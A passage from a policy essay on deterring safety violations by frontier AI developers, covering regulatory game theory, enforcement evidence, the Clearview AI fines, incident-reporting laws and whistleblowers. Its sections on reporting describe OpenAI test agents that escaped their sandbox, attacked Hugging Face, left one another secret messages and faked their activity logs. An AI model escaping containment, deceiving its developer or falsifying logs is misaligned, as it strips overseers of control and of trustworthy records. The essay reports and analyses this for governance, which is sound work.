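| Developers comply and everybody uses AI | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

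In the last row nobody checks any more, so deterrence depends entirely on the penalty. With the made-up numbers above, the penalty would have to rise from 2 to more than 10.

The conditions in the first and last rows can both be true, so an adequate penalty may fail to revive an industry that users have already abandoned. In this model, a developer without customers pays no penalties but still saves money by neglecting safety. Easy checking helps because wary users can then try a product and find out whether it has improved.

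### What a check can't do

Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments should make checking easier through audits, standard documentation and independent evaluations. This is sensible advice, but their model overstates how well checking works because it assumes that a check always reveals the truth. When diligent researchers scored AI companies on their White House commitments, they could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. An ordinary customer cannot find out whether a developer guards its model weights properly.

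A more serious problem is that a developer in the model cannot change its conduct partway through a game. Developers can switch between games, by copying others or learning from experience. The model therefore excludes a company that behaves well until its users relax and then starts cutting corners, which would do very well against users who check only occasionally after a run of good behaviour. Real companies can change course at any time, sometimes under pressure from competitors, and the model contains no competition between developers.

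Users in the model also leave because the unsafe product hurts *them*. In the earlier example of a runaway agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, the developer's paying customers may be delighted with the agent and so have no selfish reason to leave. Only the first line in the last column of the payoff table then remains, and only a legal penalty larger than the cost of safety will deter the developer. Many of the worst risks from advanced AI would fall on outsiders like the hospital, so Becker's condition is the better guide for these risks.

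### Why would a regulator bother?

Bashir and colleagues took the penalty as given, but some of them had earlier asked why anyone would impose it. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled three self-interested groups. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to comply with the rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them or cut corners. The regulators can be public agencies or private auditors.

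For developers, complying pays when:

penalty × share of users who adopt × share of regulators who enforce > cost of safety

This is Becker's condition with *p* replaced by the share of people who use AI multiplied by the share of regulators who enforce. In the numerical examples, the penalty is 1.5 and safety costs 0.5, so if everybody uses AI, developers do better by complying when more than a third of regulators enforce.

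In the basic version of the model, regulators receive funding whenever people use AI, whether or not the regulators enforce the rules. Enforcement costs them money, and punishing a violator costs them more. Regulators therefore always do better by not enforcing, so the share who enforce falls to zero. The expected penalty also falls to zero, however large the official penalty is.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to reward regulators for each violator they caught. In one set of simulations, the reward was worth 1.5 after subtracting the cost of punishing, and enforcement cost 0.5. When everybody uses AI, regulators therefore gain from enforcement only while more than a third of developers are violating the rules. Because the reward depends on the misconduct it is meant to prevent, the result is a cycle in which regulators crack down, developers comply, regulators stop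 looking, and violations return.

The second remedy was to let users see each regulator's record and refuse AI approved by a lax one. A lax regulator then loses its funding, which was 4 in the simulations, so regulators have a reason to spend 0.5 on enforcement even when every developer is complying. But when enforcement cost 5, more than the funding, the remedy failed. In some cases it made things worse, because users gave up AI that would have benefited them even without regulation.

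The model doesn't fit public agencies very well. Legislatures usually fund them, and their staff may enforce the law out of professional pride or political ambition, motives the model leaves out. It fits private auditors better. Under the White House accord, the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors themselves. An auditor whose clients would prefer an easy audit is in much the same position as the unrewarded regulator, unless customers or governments care about the auditor's record.

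### Language models as players

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, replaced the equations with language models. They gave three copies of the same model the roles of user, developer and regulator, described the payoffs from the three-group game and let them choose their moves. They ran single games and ten-round games, with GPT-4o and with Mistral Large.

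The players were often more pessimistic than theory predicts. In single games without information about regulators' records, GPT-4o's users mostly refused to trust AI. GPT-4o's regulators nevertheless enforced more than the equations predicted, especially when the reward was larger. When users could see the records, GPT-4o's players became more trusting and compliant, whereas Mistral's users withheld their trust and its developers and regulators stopped cooperating. In the ten-round games, cooperation among GPT-4o's developers and regulators declined over time, while among Mistral's it fell and then recovered.

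If replacing one language model with another reverses the apparent effect of a policy, the results reflect the language models more than the policy. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that the models' choices depended on opinions from their training data as well as on the payoffs, but did not test this. Both models are also several generations old. The results might matter to anyone who wants to let AI agents help draft or enforce regulations, but they are very weak evidence of what companies would do.

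### What happens when governments punish companies

Companies have long faced inspections, fines and prosecutions, so researchers can study whether these reduced misconduct. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the most detailed attempt to combine the evidence. Its abstract reports 106 studies and describes the quality of the evidence as low.

The review uses two kinds of effect size. Some studies compare two groups, such as companies with and without a certain type of inspection, and the effect is the gap between them in standard deviations. Others measure a correlation, for instance between the size of penalties and the amount of offending. In both cases the review counts a positive number as deterrence. These are the main averages for companies, from studies that looked at a single point in time:

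| Intervention | Kind of effect | Effects averaged | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Gap between groups | 5 | 0.021 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Gap between groups | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Gap between groups | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
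| Several interventions together | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punitive sanctions, the subject of Becker's theory, had no statistically significant effect. Regulatory policy had a large effect by one measure and none by the other. Combining several interventions had a significant effect, but a correlation of 0.114 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending. Across companies, individuals and geographic areas, the review calculated 25 averages. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence and only four were statistically significant. (The review's summary denies that regulatory policy had any significant effect on companies, but its own results section reports the 0.871 as significant, and the count of four includes it.)

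Two years later, much the same team published a narrower analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which sorted 80 effect sizes from 58 studies into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and multiple treatments. Regulatory policy was the only single strategy that significantly deterred companies, though the result varied with the type of study. Multiple treatments consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The agreement between this review and the earlier one by Simpson and colleagues adds less support than it might, because they share much of their evidence and the evaluation organisation 3ie has high confidence in the earlier review but low confidence in the later one.

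These results don't refute Becker's theory. Simpson and colleagues observe that corporate offenders usually face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm done. If *pF* was below *c* in most of the cases studied, the theory predicts that most companies would keep offending, so an average effect near zero is unsurprising. The reviews provide little evidence about the effect of a billion-dollar penalty that is likely to be imposed, because few companies have ever faced one. They provide better evidence that passing a law with penalties is not enough to deter offending.

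Deterrence is also hard to measure. Regulators tend to send inspectors to companies they already suspect, and more inspectors find more violations. Both can make enforcement look useless or even harmful. Other biases work in the opposite direction, since studies with weaker methods tended to find stronger deterrence. Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018), who included members of the team behind both reviews, later warned in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* that averaging studies is problematic because corporate crime is so loosely defined.

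Very little of this evidence comes from anything like AI. Nearly half of the effect sizes in the 2014 review concern environmental offences, and another 30% financial ones. Consumer safety, perhaps the closest category to AI safety, accounts for 0.6%.

### Certainty and severity for companies

The evidence on companies can't show whether the certainty of punishment deters them more than its severity. Simpson and colleagues put fines and the likelihood of prosecution in the same category, punitive sanctions, so their averages don't separate the effect of *F* from that of *p*. Researchers also can't calculate *p* for corporate crime as Becker did for ordinary felonies, by dividing convictions by offences, because no survey counts the corporate offences that authorities miss.

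Some indirect evidence favours certainty. The criminologist John Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, read the second review as showing that more inspections are particularly important, and called the effect "detection-driven deterrence". He also pointed to studies outside the review that link inspections to fewer workplace injuries. Injury rates are useful evidence because, unlike counts of violations, they don't rise merely because more inspectors are looking. But inspectors also teach companies how to comply, and Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend inspections with a cooperative or educational element, so a company that improves after an inspection may have done so because of what it learned rather than out of fear.

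For AI, the case for raising *p* first is mainly practical. The chance of detection can start very low, and raising it from 1% to 10% cuts the penalty needed in the earlier example from $10 billion to $1 billion, which far more companies could pay and a court would be more likely to impose. Severity still matters, because the expected penalty is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. A 5% chance of a $500 million penalty gives an expected penalty of $25 million. Doubling either the chance or the fine raises this to $50 million, and doubling both raises it to $100 million, just enough to cancel the saving from the skipped safeguard. This may partly explain why combined interventions did better than single ones in both reviews, although the studies were not designed to test it.

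## What makes a threatened sanction believable?

In the earlier example, a company that skipped a $100 million safeguard had a 10% chance of being penalized. That figure included a 40% chance that an authority would bring a case, which the company can only guess at. If the company expects the authority to back down nine times out of ten, the 40% falls to 4%, and the penalty must be ten times as large to deter the company, even though the law is as severe as before.

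Companies have grounds for such guesses because of what economists call the commitment problem. A threat is useful before the harm, when it may prevent it. Afterwards, punishing the company can't undo the damage, and it may cost the authority money, staff time or a service it needs. Let *k* be that cost and *b* the benefit of punishing, which comes mostly from deterring others later. An authority that looks only ahead will punish if:

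***b* > *k***

This condition doesn't include the size of the penalty, but a heavier penalty often raises *k*, because the company fights harder and its customers lose more if it fails. A threat to ruin a company can therefore be less believable than a threat to fine it.

*Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), uses a floodplain to illustrate the problem. The government would prefer no houses there, and if people were sure it would never pay for dams and levees, they would stay away. But they know the government will protect the houses once they are up, so they build. A law against building there would solve the problem because it would settle the matter before any houses were built.

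*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or brings a significant loss. An authority can commit itself to a sanction by arranging to suffer such a loss if it backs down. Alternatively, legislators can give the decision to someone who would lose little by punishing.

A reputation for carrying out sanctions also helps make a threat believable. A tax office can justify losing money on a single case because millions of other taxpayers are watching. A regulator of half a dozen frontier developers has less reason to do so, since it has fewer others to deter and spends far more on each case.

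### Why an authority might back down

A government hurts itself when it punishes a company whose models it uses. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only model available in the US military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive. When the Defense Department did act against Anthropic, it allowed six months to phase out Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that swapping the software takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

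Other agencies still wanted Anthropic's products after the White House tried to ban them. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described agencies clamouring for new AI tools in June. Two weeks later, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 because of White House limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

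So a government can hurt a company it depends on if it is willing to hurt its own agencies too. The episode is weaker evidence about sanctions for misconduct, because the dispute was over how the government could use the models. It does suggest that a government can lower *k* by adding a second supplier. OpenAI, Google and xAI already supplied the military's unclassified systems, and the Pentagon's talks about moving them into classified systems became more urgent as the dispute grew.

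Fear of foreign rivals can also make a threatened sanction less believable. If a regulator suspends an American developer for six months after an accident, Chinese developers gain six months to catch up. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* lists worry about China winning the AI race among the reasons bills on frontier AI have stalled in Congress. The same worry would presumably discourage officials from enforcing such a law. It should weaken the threat of a suspension more than the threat of a fine or an order to improve security, because a suspension slows research while the other two may barely affect it.

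Developers may want a believable sanction if it also binds their competitors. In the formal model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), some rules leave all developers better off by committing each of them to investments it would not otherwise make, and developers would even pay for such a rule. But the rule does not bind a rival beyond the regulator's reach, so the argument about China is hard to answer with domestic law alone.

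Regulators may also lack the experts and money to take on a large company. An authority with few engineers has to rely on the company's account of what went wrong, and one with few lawyers has a reason to settle for a small sum. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that compliance was lower when the authority's capacity, requirements, checks or enforcement tools were underdeveloped, but they had too little data on security itself to say which regime worked best.

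Even when a regulator wins, the company can delay paying. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has levied about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable. Companies like Google can afford to pay if they lose, but they gain a lot by delaying. If a company earns 10% a year on its money and puts off a €1 billion fine for six years, the fine costs it about €560 million in today's terms, unless the court adds interest.

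### The Clearview AI fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces and government agencies. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, and several regulators decided that Clearview was breaking it. Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR, also fined the company. In this table, the Dutch fine comes from the Library of Congress's *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), and the earlier fines come from Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*.

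| Regulator | Date | Fine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Still unpaid in April 2025 |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Clearview appealed, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in October 2026 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | The regulator could not serve the decision on Clearview |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | No payment by September 2024 |
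| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million | A further penalty for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | The regulator began looking into directors' personal liability |

Clearview's EU fines total €95.7 million. By October 2025, the company had paid none of them and had not challenged them in court, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb, cited in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Meanwhile, its database grew from more than 30 billion photographs, the figure in the Dutch decision, to more than 60 billion.

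Clearview AI could leave its Italian fine unpaid because it has no office in the EU. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that in 2025 the regulator was still trying to notify the company officially, with help from the US Federal Trade Commission. One of the Italian regulator's commissioners hoped that an American judge would then enforce the fine, and complained that there was no international convention for this purpose.

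France's regulator fixed its next penalty against Clearview in advance. It gave the company two months to comply and set a charge of €100,000 for each day after that, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *France’s DPA fines Clearview AI €5.2 million*. Clearview had ignored the first penalty, and the regulator then charged it €5.2 million, which equals 52 days at that rate.

The Dutch regulator therefore turned to people it might be able to reach. Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024) reports that it threatened companies that work with Clearview with "hefty fines". It also investigated whether it could fine Clearview's directors personally. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could be arrested if they travelled to Europe. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, said that cross-border criminal procedures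 are used even for stolen bikes.

In Britain, Clearview did go to court. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the UK regulator had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed this in October 2025. The Court of Appeal then heard three days of argument about whether British law covers a foreign company serving foreign governments (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). As a litigant, it has reason to exaggerate, but it may well fear losing its database more than a fine of £7.5 million.

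The European decisions may have had some effect. Clearview never fully launched in Europe, and the bans give potential customers there a reason to stay away. Even so, the case shows that the expected penalty also depends on the chance that the authority can collect the fine after it wins. Most frontier developers are easier to penalize because they have European offices and customers. A developer with no presence in Europe that publishes its model for anyone to download would be much more like Clearview.

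### Ways to make backing down harder

Legislators can fix a penalty in the statute so that officials who find a violation can't change the amount. This helps only while the statute stays in force. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act used to expose companies to damages for every scan, so an employee who clocked in by fingerprint 500 times could have 500 claims. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery. A federal appeals court applied the new limit to pending cases, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The old damages were arguably out of proportion to the harm. But companies that broke the law under the harsher rule were held to the milder one, and others will notice that lobbying after a violation can reduce the penalty.

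Independent funding and fixed terms of office help protect the people who decide on sanctions from political pressure. A regulator whose chair serves for five years, and whose budget comes from a levy on the industry, can punish a company even if ministers would rather keep it happy. But politicians can remove this protection. President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, before the end of Hanson's term. Congress can also weaken enforcement by letting a law expire. It did so in 2023 with the law behind the country's chemical-security standards, and Mitch and colleagues note that the responsible agency can no longer enforce them. A levy is also a problem when the industry is small. If three developers provide equal shares of a regulator's budget, closing one costs the regulator a third of its income, much as the regulators in the formal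 models lost money when people stopped using AI.

Another approach is to give several authorities the power to act alone. If each of five has a 20% chance of punishing a company, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one will do so is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

This calculation depends mostly on how independent the enforcers are of one another. Heise online's *Clearview* explains that because the company had no EU office, each national regulator could fine it separately for violations affecting people in its own country. But the regulators all faced the same obstacle to collecting the money, so more fines added little to the threat. Having several enforcers is more useful when different things hold them back. A state attorney general, for instance, isn't constrained by the need to run classified military networks.

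Private rights to sue make sanctions more credible still, because victims do not need the company's services and their lawyers may take a share of the winnings. Lawsuits against Clearview in the United States achieved more than European regulators did. In 2022 Clearview settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union and accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except as Illinois law allows. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, records that its only customers since then have been government agencies and their contractors. A separate class action cut off money from investors and government contracts before any judgment, according to a memo quoted in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*.

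That class action also showed the limits of suing a poor company. Clearview couldn't make a large payment at once, so the parties agreed that the people in its database would receive the value of a 23% stake in it. The victims would have gained most if the business that harmed them had prospered. In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the settlement because nobody had separately represented people outside the four states it favoured, but the court did not object in principle to paying victims with a stake.

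A bond avoids the problem of collecting a penalty because the authority takes the money first. A 1977 American law requires coal companies to post a bond before they start mining, and they get it back once they have restored the land. Delay then hurts the company, since the state already holds the money. A frontier developer could post a bond before training or releasing a model and forfeit it for a serious violation. A company that could earn 10% elsewhere would give up $100 million a year on a $1 billion bond, which Google could easily bear but a start-up could not. Regulators may also be tempted to accept a promise instead of a deposit. Several American states let large coal companies guarantee their own clean-up costs, and three of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A bond also works only on a company that needs something from the authority, such as a licence, so it would not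 have worked on Clearview, which never asked Europe for permission.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite observed that a regulator whose only sanction is closing a company will seldom use it, and they proposed a ladder of sanctions instead. The regulator begins with persuasion and, if that fails, moves to a warning, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspending the company's licence and finally revoking it. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Each step is only a little harder for the regulator to take than the one before, so the company can believe the regulator will take the next step even if it doubts that the regulator would go straight to the last.

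The lower steps of the ladder still depend on a believable threat at the top. A developer that is sure the government will never suspend a model used by government agencies has less reason to heed warnings. The method also needs repeated dealings, so that the regulator can learn how a company responds. It suits late reports and sloppy security much better than a first violation that kills people, so a regulator of frontier AI would need the power to skip steps in an emergency.

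### Permission to operate

Nuclear power and civil aviation combine several of these designs. Companies need permission to operate, inspectors visit routinely, and the regulator can withdraw permission. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The station stayed shut for about two years. The decision was easier because other power stations could supply the electricity.

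Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and the EU's aviation regulator followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, grounded it a day after that and kept it grounded for twenty months. The FAA faced a commitment problem because Boeing is one of America's largest exporters, but foreign authorities that could act alone made it hard for the FAA to keep allowing the model to fly. After a panel blew off another 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA chose a milder sanction and capped production at 38 aircraft a month.

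AI regulators could place inspectors inside a developer's offices. The inspectors would learn its systems, which would narrow the gap in expertise, and they wouldn't have to wait for a whistleblower or an accident. Regulators could also impose a cap like the FAA's, by barring a developer from taking new customers or limiting the computing power it uses for training, without switching off a service that hospitals and ministries rely on.

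Requiring permission before release may be the most valuable feature, because nobody depends on a model that isn't out yet. The burden of punishment, *k*, is therefore much lower than it would be a year later. Just Security's article on Mythos proposes that regulators test models before release and have the power to withhold them from the market. To protect innovation, regulators would not interfere in developers' training or testing. But OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a regulator with power only over releases could not have intervened until the damage was done.

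Other features of nuclear regulation will be harder to apply to AI. Nuclear engineers have decades of experience with how reactors fail, and a reactor can't move abroad or copy itself. AI developers release models every few weeks, and there is no comparable agreement on which tests a safe model must pass. Once a developer has published a model's weights, revoking the developer's licence won't stop others from using the model. Mitch and colleagues expect a mandatory regime with inspections and suspensions to provide the strongest security of the options they compare, but also to burden the industry most.

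### Honest mistakes

An automatic penalty for violations will sometimes fall on a developer that did its best. This is likely with tests of AI models because their results depend partly on chance. Suppose a compliant model has a 95% chance of passing each of twenty independent tests. Its chance of passing them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A rule that punished any failure would therefore punish nearly two-thirds of the developers of such models.

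Some requirements also let non-compliant companies pass. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) studies when a regulator that sees only a limited sample of a model's behaviour can exclude every non-compliant provider without excluding compliant ones. One condition is that mixing two non-compliant models at random must not produce a compliant one. A rule that a model must be accurate for every group of users fails this condition. If the minimum is 70%, a model that scores 60% for women and 90% for men breaks the rule, and so does a model with the reverse scores. But a provider that answers each query with one of the two, chosen with equal probability, scores 75% for both groups and would escape a penalty tied to the rule.

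These are good reasons to be careful about what triggers a penalty, but they don't require leaving everything to an official's judgment. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as it does so in advance. A failed test could automatically trigger a second test and a deadline for repairs, while hiding the failure could trigger a heavy fine, also automatically. Luck has much less effect on whether a company reports a result within three days than on the result itself.

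Some honest mistakes will still fit the description of a serious violation. The law could let the authority waive the penalty in these cases if it publishes its reasons and if victims or another authority can challenge them in court. An official who forgave a company only because the government needed its models would then have to defend that decision in public.

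## How would misconduct come to light?

The earlier calculation of a company's 10% chance of paying a penalty assumed a 50% chance that somebody would discover the violation. That may be too high for frontier AI. Skipping a safety test usually causes no immediate harm, and most of the evidence stays in the developer's logs, its internal messages and the memories of its staff. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with aviation, where regulators can make sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and with finance, where they have privileged access to new products.

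Victims sometimes discover misconduct before the developer does. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But if the agents had escaped their test environment and gone no further, nobody outside OpenAI would have had anything to detect. For the same reason, outsiders can't count the escapes that developers haven't disclosed.

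In those cases the information has to come from the company's own reports, an employee, an auditor or an investigator who can demand documents.

### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

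The definition of a critical safety incident relies on another term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Four kinds of incident count:

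| Reportable incident | Did the July intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, the harm was far too small |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, OpenAI lost control but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

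Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later added that the law was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Only the last row of the table is open to dispute. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found it unclear in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to solve their task. Better evidence came in late August, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research published an investigation. Mission Local reports that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like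 deception. Snow had given the state's view before the investigation was published.

The law also exempts deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. KQED read this exemption as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower, since OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive. The harder requirement is materially increased catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that agents able to break into another company and falsify their logs plainly meet it, but OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the episode came nowhere near killing 50 people. California's reading is defensible, but a court might not share it.

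Arnold and Llerena object more generally that the test is circular. A developer can't tell whether it must report until it knows whether its model was deceptive and what this implies about future catastrophes, which is what reporting is meant to help somebody find out.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a shorter deadline but the same gap. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it gives developers 72 hours to report. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a critical safety incident exactly as California's law and Illinois's SB 315 do, so the shorter deadline would have made no difference to an incident like July's.

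Even a reportable incident may yield little information. On their reporting forms, California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's new oversight office can write rules and might use them to ask for more. California exempts the reports from public records requests. It will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from 2027.

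SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries can cover unreleased models, but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments. Arnold and Llerena point out that such an arrangement gives companies an incentive to assess less rigorously, or not at all.

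OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through a third party's security and expose its confidential information. An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suspects that the request would also burden competitors less able to afford the monitoring. OpenAI could be motivated by both safety and competition. A more serious problem is that the proposed definition focuses on third parties, so an incident might still go unreported if an agent disabled OpenAI's internal monitoring and an engineer caught it before it reached the internet.

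Kolt and colleagues would include such near misses. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of stolen weights or loss of control even when no harm results, and of events that are unexpected or reveal a security failure. Because this would produce many more reports, some of them trivial, they would let developers report most events periodically and in aggregate, and save urgent notices for the worst. It seems reasonable to accept the extra reports in order to learn about a dangerous weakness before it hurts someone.

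### Employees who speak up

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. They could lose shares they had already earned if they refused, and the agreement barred them from mentioning that it existed if they signed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. After the press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise.

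In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal.

SB 53 partly fixes this. It protects employees who report that they reasonably believe their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company isn't breaking a law. It also protects those who report violations of SB 53 itself. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who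 reported, and show the reports to directors and officers every quarter, except that a report isn't shown to any director or officer it accuses.

The weakness of California's AI law is that its whistleblower protections extend only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The definition may well exclude contractors, as well as an engineer who runs training jobs and notices something odd. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report a breach of the law, but not those who report a danger that doesn't break any law.

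The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
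| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, and contractors too in the defence-bill version | Substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of law | Before Congress in August 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

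The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an encrypted online channel in November 2025 where insiders can report anonymously. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But it doesn't cover grave risks that break no EU rule, which is the limitation that troubled the 13 signatories.

Retaliation is hard to prove under any of these laws. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after the executive objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 makes such cases easier to bring. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence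 that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Protection alone may not persuade many people to come forward. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Most of the employees whose names became known lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their responsibilities change. In health care, where a whistleblower can receive a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins a retaliation case but offers no reward, and an employee giving up $2 million of shares would need a large one.

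### Who hires the auditor?

An auditor can look for problems that no employee has reported. Mission Local reports that California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required annual outside audits of leading AI companies, and that SB 53, the narrower law that followed, does not require them. Under the White House accord, developers have promised to hire outside auditors, so each company chooses and pays its own.

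Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of that arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to submit yearly audits by private firms, which the factories hired. The researchers worked with the state's regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. Factories in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers changed several things:

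- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover an honest audit.
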